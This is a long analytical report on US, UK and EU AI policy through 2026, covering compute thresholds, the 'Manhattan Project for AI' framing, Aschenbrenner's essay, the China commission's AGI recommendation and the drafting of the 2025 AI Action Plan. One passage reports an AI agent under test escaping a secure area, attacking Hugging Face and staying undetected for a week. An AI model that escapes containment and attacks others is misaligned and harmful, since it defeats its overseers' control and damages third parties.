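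Loi and colleagues, who work with the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, take long-term risks seriously but reject a common way of calculating them. In that calculation, preventing extinction would save countless future generations, so even a 1 percent chance of success seems to outweigh anything a government could do for people alive today. They also argue that worrying about the distant future costs companies nothing. However, technology investors fought hard against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on safety tests that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. The bill would also have made companies liable for catastrophic harm, and the investors' opposition suggests that the framing can threaten their profits.

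People who believe the risk is real don't need to appeal to future generations to argue that it matters, either. A 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive means 80 million expected deaths. The stronger objection is that nobody knows whether the chance is 1 percent, because no one can measure how often such an event happens.

Hogarth wrote that present and future harms "overlap in important ways" and that governments should tackle both. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, likewise mentioned misinformation and malicious use when he released the statement. Evidence could partly settle whether governments can do both, but the critics don't compare what governments spent or enacted on present harms before and after 2023. The official texts of that year usually covered both.

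Loss of control has since become less hypothetical. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent had reportedly been outside for a week before OpenAI noticed (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). The incident was a long way from causing extinction, but it supports the premise that developers can fail to contain the systems they build.

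### What remained after January 2025

The federal reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked Biden's order, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the order still set a precedent by showing that such reporting was workable. This assessment is generous because few models had reached the reporting threshold.

Later rules reused the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, and it outlasted the order. Biden's January 2025 rule on chip exports also placed controls on models trained with more than that. This made a safety threshold part of the race with China, until the Trump administration dropped that rule too. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but in September 2025 he signed a narrower law that uses the same threshold to decide which developers must publish their safety plans.

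The EU's threshold has lasted best because it is in a statute. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must then evaluate the model and reduce its risks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the computation used for the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, so this fixed threshold will also cover more and more of them. Britain kept its institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

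Security was also the main justification for American action in 2026. Trump signed his June order on assessing advanced models after Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied him against an earlier version. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, criticised the administration for restricting access to Anthropic's models over "vaguely specified national security concerns".

By July 2026, more than 125 British lawmakers had backed a campaign by the group ControlAI for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. The campaign's leading supporter in Parliament, Luciana Berger, still describes the danger as existential. She told Ahmed that success would mean official recognition, "guardrails" and serious investment in Britain's own AI.

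## "A Manhattan Project for AI": from essay to commission to executive order

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI usually want the US government to back a crash programme to build AGI before China does. People in Silicon Valley were using the phrase by 2015. It reached a congressional commission's top recommendation in November 2024 and an executive order a year later. A popular account largely credits one essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*.

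### What the comparison claims

The Manhattan Project comparison implies that AI development has one definite goal, that the state should direct it in secret, and that speed matters more than cost because an enemy is working on the same thing.

The Manhattan Project analogy suits the physical side of AI best. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes how army engineers under General Leslie Groves built entire cities at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos in under two years. AI data centres also need land, electricity and fast construction, and a government can help with all three.

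The Manhattan Project's goal is harder to transfer to AI. A test explosion could show that the bomb worked, but experts have no agreed test for AGI, so officials could not easily tell whether a contractor had delivered it. State direction made sense in 1942 because no company would have built an atomic bomb by itself. The project cost about $2 billion (roughly $30 billion in today's money). Four American technology companies planned to spend about 20 times that inflation-adjusted amount in 2026 alone, so a government programme would have to offer something other than money.

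Secrecy would be difficult too. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year studying how a national project might work and say they interviewed more than 100 specialists. They run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security, and they favour preparing for such a project. But they found that American data centres depend on Chinese-made components and that many researchers at the leading companies are Chinese nationals. They believe Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all of these companies. Until that changes, they write, "there is no lead for us to lose", because China could copy each advance. Readers cannot check much of this because most interviewees are anonymous and the published version has long redactions. If it is right, spending more on AI research without first securing it would also help China.

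The history of the original Manhattan Project is also a weak argument for urgency. Its scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but Germany never came close. American investigators had largely established this by late 1944, yet the work continued. The American monopoly lasted only four years, until the Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its own bomb in 1949. AI might also pursue goals of its own, a risk that the scientists at Los Alamos did not face with the bomb.

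### Altman's two Manhattan Projects

Sam Altman used the comparison long before it reached Congress. In May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk to suggest a Manhattan Project for AI, according to the journalist Andrew Marantz on WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI that December. Marantz pointed out that the comparison requires an equivalent of the Nazis, which could be China when the subject was national security or Google when it was business.

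Altman reportedly used the comparison again in 2017, when he told US intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project". This comes from a *New Yorker* investigation by Marantz and Ronan Farrow, which they discussed on a Lawfare podcast (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*). Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, relays the investigation's finding that intelligence agencies looked for evidence of such a programme and found none.

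Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, which draws on the same investigation, says that Altman repeated the claim to officials. It also describes an internal OpenAI plan to raise money from governments. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, called the plan a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation would need to fund OpenAI, because refusing would seem dangerous. OpenAI dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit.

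This is evidence that a company with something to gain used the comparison to ask for public money, but not that the request worked. The account appeared nine years after the conversations and does not connect them to any later government document.

### "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the company fired him in 2024. According to Harris and Harris, he had written an internal memo criticising the company's security, and OpenAI allegedly fired him for leaking sensitive information. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay of about 165 pages.

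The first half of the essay is a forecast. Aschenbrenner measured progress in "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. He estimated that hardware and algorithms were each roughly tripling effective compute every year, for a combined factor of about ten. In the four years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, he wrote, models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a clever secondary-school pupil. He expected another jump of that size to produce systems able to do an AI researcher's job by about 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies and fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. Superintelligence would probably follow before 2030.

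In the second half, Aschenbrenner argued that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, no start-up could protect it from foreign spies or be trusted to control it. He therefore predicted that the government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, in what he called "The Project". He thought this might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with a contractor such as Lockheed Martin more than outright nationalisation. Harris and Harris summarise his view of the timing as follows. A frightening demonstration or accident would alarm the security agencies, and proposals that now seemed outrageous would soon reach the president.

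The essay's forecast and its policy proposals depend on each other less than it suggests. A reader could accept the forecast and conclude that the United States and China should negotiate limits before 2027, or reject it and still want the government to protect AI companies from spies. Aschenbrenner's case for The Project also depends on his prediction that China would make an all-out effort once its leaders understood what was at stake.

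Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest. He disclosed in the essay that he had founded an AGI-focused investment firm, which stood to gain if the industry grew. This is a reason to read the essay with care, although he had held similar views about security while still at OpenAI.

Ivanka Trump, the former president's daughter, recommended Aschenbrenner's essay on X in September 2024. Harris and Harris write that people in Silicon Valley had for years discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, and that the idea "hit the mainstream" when Aschenbrenner published the essay.

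### What the commission recommended

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan advisory panel that Congress created in 2000 to report each year on relations with China. The first recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The wording is in the report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024).

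One of the commission's two specific proposals was to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to fund those contracts. Congress normally provides money a year at a time, which makes companies wary of building something expensive for a single government customer. A contract covering several years reduces that risk.

The other was a "DX rating" for AI equipment. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can attach a priority rating to an order, and the supplier must then fill it before ordinary commercial orders. There are two ratings, DX and DO, and DX takes precedence. The Pentagon reserves it for a small number of programmes. With a DX rating, the project would go to the front of the queue for chips, transformers and cooling equipment. Because the rating does not increase the supply, hospitals, power companies and other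 AI developers could wait longer.

The recommendation gave no budget, lead agency or deadline, and did not cover testing or controlling the finished system. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former Senate aide, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He described the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme as contracts with industry too. Companies such as DuPont did build and run parts of the bomb project, but under army command.

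Axios also asked Kuiken about the danger of people losing control of AGI. He replied that there were "definitely risks along the way", and that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one. His reply addressed who should own AGI but not how the owner would control it.

### The evidence about China

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters when the report came out that "China is racing towards AGI". The chapter on technology does not support that claim. Its pages on chips, computing power, models and data describe the Chinese government's aim to lead in AI, but they mention AGI only in the recommendation that the United States build it.

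Much of what the chapter reports suggests that China was behind. It says the United States led in most components of AI, including advanced chips and total computing power. It quotes Alibaba's chairman as saying in April 2024 that Chinese companies were at least two years behind American ones, and it suggests that censorship could hold back Chinese models. Its account of the Chinese army relies partly on a CSET study of nearly 2,000 contracts from 2020. Of these, 119 appeared to involve AI, and the largest group, 38 percent of the 119, was for autonomous vehicles.

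Critics compared the recommendation to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a nonexistent Soviet lead in long-range missiles. Kuiken told Axios that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time and should not wait for intelligence agencies to report that China had moved ahead. That reasoning would justify a crash programme against almost any threat officials could imagine. Two months after the report, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many Americans, but it did not show that the Chinese government was running a programme to reach AGI.

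The chapter also contains technical mistakes. It refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed; the first ChatGPT ran on a model called GPT-3.5. It calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model", and says generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text, images, audio, video, and code". Defenders replied that someone can get such details wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. That is fair, but the errors suggest that no AI specialist read the final draft closely.

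The definition of AGI is a more serious problem because the programme's goal depends on it. The commission described AGI both as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains and as systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system equal to an average professional would meet the first description but not the second. The government and a company could therefore disagree about whether the company had fulfilled the kind of contract the commission wanted.

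The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission repeated the definition in the glossary of *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from March. The paper's own argument is about the industrial data that China gathers by using AI in its factories. The paper warns that China could gain an advantage this way even if the United States succeeded in limiting the computing power available to train Chinese models. If so, reaching AGI first would not settle the competition.

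### Whether the essay led to the recommendation

The essay's timing, content and reception are only weak evidence that it influenced the commission's report. It came out five months before the report, so commissioners had time to read it and it could still have been fresh in their minds. Both texts called for the United States to reach AGI before China with government help, and people in Washington were talking about the essay that summer. These facts would be nearly as likely if the commission had got the idea elsewhere.

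The commission could have taken the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI from sources other than the essay. In May 2024, a month before the essay, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank Eric Schmidt had set up after his own commission closed, published *Vision for Competitiveness*, a blueprint for American strategy modelled on NSC-68, a 1950 paper that shaped American policy in the Cold War. *Vision for Competitiveness* called 2025 to 2030 a critical window and said the country should devote its collective effort to winning the race to AGI. It cited the Manhattan Project, the space race and the Covid vaccines as examples of what government, universities and companies could do together. Unlike the commission's recommendation, it also called for investment in reducing the risks of misuse and of AI that doesn't share human goals, though it warned against letting those risks dominate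 the public story.

The comparison was circulating among Republicans too. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) reported in July that allies of Donald Trump had drafted an order for a series of "Manhattan Projects" in military technology and a review of "burdensome regulations". They could have taken the phrase from Aschenbrenner's month-old essay, but they used it in the plural and for weapons.

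The best account of the commission's own discussions comes from Kuiken, who told Axios what he had said to his fellow commissioners "when I put this idea on the table". He cited the danger of a Chinese surprise as his reason and did not mention the essay. At a hearing on the report, he said that if China got to AGI first, the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2024). Aschenbrenner made the same argument, but so had many others in the decade since Bostrom's book.

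Accounts that concentrate on Helberg may therefore focus on the wrong commissioner. He was the report's most prominent advocate in the press, and he had his own reasons to favour it. He was a senior adviser to Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the armed forces, and had written a 2021 book about technological conflict with China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), the record of a hearing held four months before the essay appeared, lists an opening statement by Helberg. The report's technology chapter cites this hearing as a source. Because the recommendation would have sent public money to AI companies, Helberg's ties to Palantir make it reasonable to suspect industry capture. But Kuiken says that he proposed the idea himself, which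 counts against at least the simplest version of that suspicion.

The chapter's endnotes on chips, computing power, models and data cite newspapers, think tanks and Chinese government documents, but not Aschenbrenner. This is only weak evidence that the commission didn't borrow from his famous essay, because it cited no source at all for the recommendation itself, its most important proposal.

The commission's recommendation to build AGI omits the most distinctive part of Aschenbrenner's plan, which was for the government to secure AI companies' research and models before spies could steal them. The measures it does include, multiyear contracts and a DX rating, are ordinary defence procurement tools that a former Senate aide could suggest without having read any essay about AI.

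The essay probably made it easier to propose a government AGI project without sounding eccentric, and Kuiken may well have read it. But Schmidt's think tank had already published a similar goal and the same historical comparison, so the commission could have made much the same recommendation without Aschenbrenner's essay.

### The Genesis Mission

A year after the report, Congress had not created the programme. On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, that called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order applied the comparison to a different project from the one the report had recommended.

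The order requires the Energy Department to build a platform that combines its supercomputers, the government's scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. The platform is meant to speed up research on problems such as nuclear fusion, new materials and medicines, and the order does not include AGI among its goals.

| | The commission's proposal, November 2024 | The Genesis order, November 2025 |
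|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get to AGI before China | Speed up scientific research with AI |
| Who would act | Congress, the executive branch and the defence secretary | Mainly the Energy Department |
| Role of companies | Multiyear government contracts | Research partnerships |
| Priority for supplies | DX rating | None |
| Money | New funding, no amount given | Whatever Congress had provided or would provide |
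| First deadline | None | A list of at least 20 scientific problems within 60 days |

The work had started before the order. In July 2025 Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare its laboratories' data for AI models and make it available to researchers through a shared computing system. In December the department announced more than $320 million of investments under the Genesis name, about a hundredth of the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. It also announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. In February 2026 it published 26 problems for the mission to work on.

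The Energy Department could have made the Manhattan Project comparison without an essay, since it inherited the project's laboratories at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Its secretary, Chris Wright, was already comparing AI to the project in early 2025, and the order mentions the department's origins. Congress had funded part of the work four months before the order, so the comparison looks more like a justification for an existing programme than the reason for it.

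*Genesis* is also the title of a book about AI by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, published in the same week as the commission's report. The word is too common for the shared name to suggest that Schmidt influenced the order.

The order gave the department until 21 August 2026 to try to demonstrate a working version of the platform on at least one problem, and until 24 November to send the president a first annual report. Meeting both deadlines would give scientists a better research tool, but would not require any progress towards AGI, which the companies are still pursuing mostly with their investors' money.

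## The 2025 AI Action Plan: consultation, drafters and company proposals

President Trump launched *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, four months before the Genesis order. Few national AI strategies have left so much evidence of how officials wrote them. The government published the public comments it received, and researchers have analysed them. The main staff drafter left the White House less than three weeks after the launch and gave several long interviews.

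### The request for comments

Trump's order of 23 January 2025 gave officials 180 days to write the plan. Two weeks later, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) asked the public for ideas on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It said the plan would define the actions needed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and would keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding companies back. It blamed President Biden's AI order for holding them back with such requirements. Respondents could write about almost any topic, from energy to privacy, but officials had already chosen the goal and identified burdensome requirements as the obstacle.

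Officials asked for suggestions before they had written the AI Action Plan, and the public never saw a draft. Agencies usually publish the text of a proposed regulation so that people can object to particular passages. Without a draft, people commenting on the plan could offer ideas but could not correct anything in it.

Every response had to state that the government could reuse its contents "without attribution". This statement appears at the top of the submissions from OpenAI and from CDT (2025), a civil liberties group, so its presence in OpenAI's is not evidence of a special arrangement with the White House.

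### Who replied

The government published 10,068 responses in April. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) that 9,313 of them, or about 93 percent, came from individuals. About 95 percent of these individual responses were about AI and copyright, and many dealt with the effect on artists. More than 90 percent of the individual responses were very short and negative, and offered little that an official could turn into policy.

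The think tank then used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from 721 submissions by organisations. Infrastructure was among the largest topics, with 1,129 recommendations, while only 194 concerned export controls and 156 open-source AI. Companies developing the most advanced models wrote mostly about infrastructure, deregulation and engagement abroad, and tended to avoid ethics and civil rights.

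In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) sorted the same responses by who wrote them and what the writers wanted. They read 45 submissions closely and used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify the whole set.

| Group | Responses | Read closely |
|---|---|---|
| Big Tech | 16 | 16 |
| Small Tech, including venture capital firms | 249 | 9 |
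| Civil society, including individuals and trade associations | 9,318 | 20 |
| Discarded as unserious, off-topic or too vague | 485 | 0 |

"Civil society" here is broad enough to include artists writing on their own behalf, JPMorgan Chase, the US Chamber of Commerce and a lobby group for software companies. The 45 submissions that the researchers read closely all came from organisations, so their detailed findings offer little information about the individuals who wrote most of the responses.

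The model also gave each response up to two of six labels, such as "accelerationist", "safety advocate" or "national security hawk". In a trial, about 85 percent of the labels from Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo matched, but both models could have made the same mistakes. The instructions also blurred the distinction between accelerationists and hawks, which matters for the race framing. They listed "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase, but classed comments about American leadership in international competition as hawkish. A company that used the race to argue against regulation could have received either label.

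In a close reading of the proposals, Carvão and colleagues found that nearly all the technology companies wanted the United States to lead in AI, and that many wanted federal law to override state AI laws. The companies disagreed about much else. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed, while IBM and Microsoft argued that people would adopt AI only if they trusted it. Anthropic wanted the government to require safety tests if there was evidence of critical national security risks. It also asked for export restrictions on some model weights, whereas Meta opposed such restrictions on open models. The industry therefore had no single position on these questions for the White House to adopt.

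### What the plan took up and left out

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the comments from 755 organisations with the 28-page plan. The plan includes three common requests: more AI education and retraining, more electricity and data centres, and closer cooperation between government, companies and universities. It goes further than most commenters did on data centres by recommending faster permits and looser environmental rules.

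The plan leaves out three other common requests. It gives no guidance on copyright, although many organisations and nearly all the individuals had raised the issue. It does not propose a federal privacy law or a system of limits on high-risk uses of AI, such as those in medicine or lending.

The plan may have left out a privacy law simply because its drafters confined themselves to what the executive branch could do with its existing powers and money, and only Congress can pass a law. This explains the silence on copyright less well, because OpenAI's submission had listed several things officials could do without Congress, such as taking a position in court cases. Trump sided with AI developers on copyright in his speech at the launch, so officials were evidently thinking about the subject. They may have left it out of the plan because any position would have angered either the artists or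 the companies.

The plan also contains things few organisations had asked for. Only a handful prioritised opposition to "woke AI", but it became a priority in the plan and the subject of an executive order signed the same day. The plan also tells the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to review investigations begun under Biden in case they "unduly burden AI innovation".

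The association also lists the plan's measures against state AI laws among the new ideas. This is doubtful, since Google, Meta, OpenAI, several venture capital firms and the main trade associations had all asked for federal rules to replace state ones. The analysis describes themes as frequent or rare without counting them, so readers can't tell how many organisations must raise a subject for it to count as a trend.

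Even where the plan agrees with the comments, the comments may not be the reason. The administration was already promoting energy and data centres, and would probably have included them if nobody had written in. The plan's omissions are better evidence of how much the comments mattered. Copyright drew the most comments but the plan omits it, so the number of comments did not determine the contents.

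### Three of OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI's submission, signed by its head of global affairs (Lehane (2025)), runs to 15 pages, the maximum allowed. In this case the company took language from the government, opening with a quotation from Trump's order on American dominance. The quotation accidentally drops the word "AI", so the policy becomes "America's global dominance".

Three of the company's proposals have counterparts in the plan. The comparison below draws on IAPP for state laws, the law firm Katten's summary *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* for exports, and Bullock's *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) for testing.

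| Subject | OpenAI's proposal, March 2025 | The plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Companies that join a voluntary federal partnership get relief from state rules on the security of advanced models | Agencies "consider a state's AI regulatory climate when making funding decisions" |
| Exports | Keep Biden's three tiers of countries, but put more of them in the top tier and promote "democratic AI" | The Commerce and State Departments work with industry to export American AI |
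| Testing | A federal office develops standards for evaluating the national security risks of advanced models | The government evaluates advanced models, which "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" |

OpenAI and the AI Action Plan both objected to state AI laws but proposed different remedies. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025 and warned that the "patchwork" would slow innovation. It proposed that companies share information with the federal government in return for legal protection, and acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress. The plan instead uses federal grants to put pressure on the states without an act of Congress.

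The plan adopted the general aim of OpenAI's export proposal but not its framework, because the administration had scrapped Biden's AI diffusion rule in May. David Sacks had the same idea of what winning meant, so the aim may not have come from OpenAI.

On testing, the plan matches OpenAI's proposal fairly closely, but Anthropic also made requests in this area. It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created, and to build up its ability to test models. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" the institute. The institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is consistent with both requests.

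OpenAI made its boldest use of the race argument on copyright. Lehane wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies lost fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. The drafters accepted the race framing throughout the plan but left out the copyright argument.

### How an essayist came to write the plan

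Dean Ball had spent about ten years at think tanks when he started *Hyperdimensional*, a newsletter on AI, in January 2024. He became known for criticising SB 1047, the California bill on AI safety tests. In the weeks after Trump's election that November, he published the essay "Here's What I Think We Should Do". People who were about to join the administration got in touch, and he was soon talking to Michael Kratsios, Trump's choice to run OSTP. Ball gives this account in a summer 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, and says he never applied for a job.

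The essay seems to have mattered mainly because it got its author hired. He then drafted the plan himself, so he did not need to persuade another drafter. As with the CSET researchers who joined Biden's White House, the appointment may also reflect what his new employers already thought, since Kratsios had little reason to hire a critic of AI regulation unless he wanted less regulation.

Ball worked at the White House for four months and left in August 2025, so he must have arrived around mid-April, about a month after the comment period ended. In a later essay for Hyperdimensional, he writes that he spent much of his first two weeks on a first draft and that it was "not, in the grand scheme of things, that different" from the published plan. He told the newsletter Statecraft, in *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, that the text was about 75 percent similar to the final version by late April.

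He could write this quickly because he had done most of the research before he took the job. He now advises anyone going into government to arrive with ideas "fully baked", because there is no time to develop them there. Officials expected him to approve another department's speech within two hours, or to decide in 20 minutes on a question that deserved weeks. This resembles Kingdon's account of advocates who wait for a policy window, except that this advocate joined the government and did the writing himself.

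### Who had to agree

OSTP has a small staff and cannot give other agencies orders. Its advantage was that it "held the pen", meaning it kept the master copy and decided what to do when agencies asked for conflicting changes. Ball says he held the pen himself for most of the process.

The plan has three pillars, each with about a dozen objectives. Each objective has a paragraph of explanation and a list of recommended actions. The White House would normally send a draft policy to every agency with an interest in it and bring them together to discuss it. Ball instead sent each agency only the objectives that concerned it and asked it to approve those. He told Statecraft that this meant 20 to 40 separate negotiations going on at once. The Commerce Department saw nearly the whole plan because the department appears in it so often. Other White House offices received the full text about a month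 before publication, and the agencies got it just before release.

Ball did this because he did not want every career official commenting on every subject, which he thought would have killed some of the best ideas. He also worried about leaks, which officials sometimes use to stop a proposal they dislike. Before sending out some passages, he had AI models imitate the agencies so he could anticipate their objections.

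The negotiations took about two and a half months. Ball discussed them on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, recorded on his last day in the job (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). Some agencies corrected technical errors or questioned whether the government should take a proposed action at all. Others said they lacked the staff or money to carry out a recommendation, and the drafters narrowed it. Agencies also competed to be mentioned, ideally in every bullet point. Ball found reaching agreement much harder than writing the first draft.

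This process was easier than it would have been for a binding text. The plan's more than 90 recommendations to agencies use "should" rather than "shall". Ball also led the drafting of the executive orders that Trump signed at the launch. Those orders do use "shall" and went through the usual review.

These accounts warrant some caution because they come from one man describing his own achievement. But he writes that he was not the only author, "not by a mile", and admits that his first meeting with the agencies was a disaster. Kratsios publicly thanked him for his "tremendous work on the AI Action Plan", according to MeriTalk. The interviews are also consistent on the main point, that a draft close to the final text existed by about the end of April.

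### An earlier article and a passage of the plan

On 3 April 2025, shortly before Ball joined the White House, he and two co-authors published *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation*. Carvão and colleagues cite it as part of a campaign against what its supporters see as premature government intrusion. Within weeks Ball was drafting a plan under which agencies with AI funding to award would "limit funding" to states whose AI rules might make it less effective. Under the plan, the Federal Communications Commission would also examine whether state AI rules interfere with its work.

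The article and the passage make the same complaint, and the same person worked on both, which is much stronger evidence of a link than shared wording would be. But the link does not explain why the White House wanted the passage. The president called for a single national standard at the launch, and much of the technology industry had asked for one.

Ball may have influenced how far the passage went. He said in *Scaling Laws* that months before taking the job he had told reporters that a general ban on state AI laws would fail politically and be bad policy. He describes the plan's measures as narrower, aimed at the state bills that regulate most heavily and not at laws on matters such as deepfakes. But the plan does not define a bad "regulatory climate", so an agency could read the passage more broadly than he intended.

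Open-source AI is a weaker example. Just Security lists a November 2024 article by Ball and Keegan McBride, "The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race", and the plan also encourages open models. But Meta, IBM and Cloudflare had made the same argument in their comments, so the plan would probably have covered open models without Ball.

One passage in the plan shows how an idea can enter a strategy without its slogan. In a June 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball says the plan refers indirectly to the military taking over the country's data centres in a national crisis. He calls this a "Leopold Aschenbrenner idea" and says the plan words it so mundanely that most readers miss it. He does not say he took it from *Situational Awareness*, but the passage may owe more to Aschenbrenner's thinking than the China commission's much more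 famous recommendation did, even though a search for his phrases would not find it.

Ball says he wrote some of the plan this way on purpose. He expected officials in Washington to take advanced AI more seriously within a year or two, and hoped they would then reread the plan and see more in it.

### Whether the consultation changed the plan

The comment period closed about a month before Ball started writing, early enough for the comments to influence the draft. Ball read many of them and told Statecraft that a few were "extremely useful", especially specific suggestions about electricity for data centres, a subject he had to learn quickly. Dairy farmers made him think about AI in agriculture, though he never found enough good proposals for a section on it. He also acknowledges that the White House turned down some "great ideas" from the public to keep the plan short.

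This suggests that the consultation improved some details of the plan. It did not change the aims, which officials had announced before anyone replied, and the thousands of people who wrote about copyright had no visible effect on the text. Ball called many of their letters heartfelt, but in a plan for American dominance he could use an engineer's proposal for connecting data centres to the grid, not a short letter objecting to AI. A consultation of this kind favours people who accept the government's goal and have the expertise to help achieve it.

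The published comments also cover only part of what the drafters heard. Ball estimates that he met hundreds of people from outside government, possibly more than a thousand, while working on the plan. There is no public record of these conversations comparable to OpenAI's 15-page comment. They could have influenced the plan more than the comments did, especially between late April and July, when the text was still changing.

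It is hard to establish from the outcome that AI companies captured the process. Large AI companies got much of what they wanted, including faster permits, help with exports and little new regulation, but the administration had already promised most of this in January. No company consistently won on the questions that divided them. OpenAI did not get the export tiers or copyright policy it wanted, and Anthropic did not get required testing.

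Ball was due to start at OpenAI on 6 July 2026, to lead a team that helps its management "shape frontier AI policy", according to Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?*. He had left the White House nearly a year earlier, and he opposed heavy AI regulation before he held either job. OpenAI, like the White House before it, may simply have hired someone who already agreed with it on many issues. The move is better evidence that few people do this kind of work than that OpenAI was returning a favour.

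Drafts from before and after particular meetings would show much more. OSTP is legally an agency, so people can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act, which EPIC used to get the emails of Eric Schmidt's commission. The government can withhold internal deliberations, but even a dated draft from late April would show whether Ball's 75 percent figure is right.

### What had been carried out by late 2026

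The plan has no legal force, so its effects depend on what agencies have done since. Ball estimated in June 2026 that the government had completed 30 to 40 percent of it, which would be around 30 recommendations. Nobody outside government can fully check this figure, because some of the military and intelligence work is classified.

| Area | What had happened | Connection to the plan |
|---|---|---|
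| Government purchases of AI, data centre permits and exports | Trump signed three executive orders at the launch | Direct |
| Data centres on federal land | The Energy Department asked for proposals for a site in Idaho in September 2025 | Partial, since Biden's officials had pushed the idea harder |
| Scientific data | The Energy Department began preparing its laboratories' data for AI models | One of the plan's objectives, but Congress funded the work the same month |
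| Electricity grid | By June 2026 the federal energy regulator was close to announcing a faster way to connect very large users | Ball says it followed from the plan |
| Military use of AI | Faster than Ball had expected | Direct, but partly classified |

Ball also praises the administration's work on nuclear power, though he says it was not directly in the plan. Other policies went against the plan. Its drafters wanted the rest of the world to depend on American AI, and after leaving government Ball travelled abroad telling worried foreigners that the United States would not suddenly cut them off. Then, by his account, the administration gave about 90 minutes' notice before imposing export controls on frontier models for everyone outside the United States.

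The plan gave the renamed AI Safety Institute a role in testing, but Trump's June 2026 order assigned much of the new testing of advanced models to intelligence agencies, and many of the details would be secret. Ball objected that the public might not even know which models existed. By then the government was taking the risks more seriously than in 2025, as Ball had hoped, but not in the way he had recommended.

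In his view, career civil servants and junior appointees had read the plan and were carrying it out fairly well. He did not think senior officials had rejected it, but cabinet secretaries mostly reacted to events, and when a new model alarmed them, they did not ask what the plan recommended. He thought they were starting to "reinvent" some of its ideas on their own, including outside evaluations and more technical expertise in government.

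Something similar may have happened with chips that autumn. The plan had recommended exploring ways to verify where exported AI chips were. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that companies renting out its chips would have to check who was using them and where, which is close to what the drafters had in mind. But the announcement came during a spying scandal and three days before its chief executive faced questions in the Senate. Those pressures explain the timing much better than a 16-month-old recommendation.

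## "Woke AI", "patchwork" and "Super Intelligence" in executive orders

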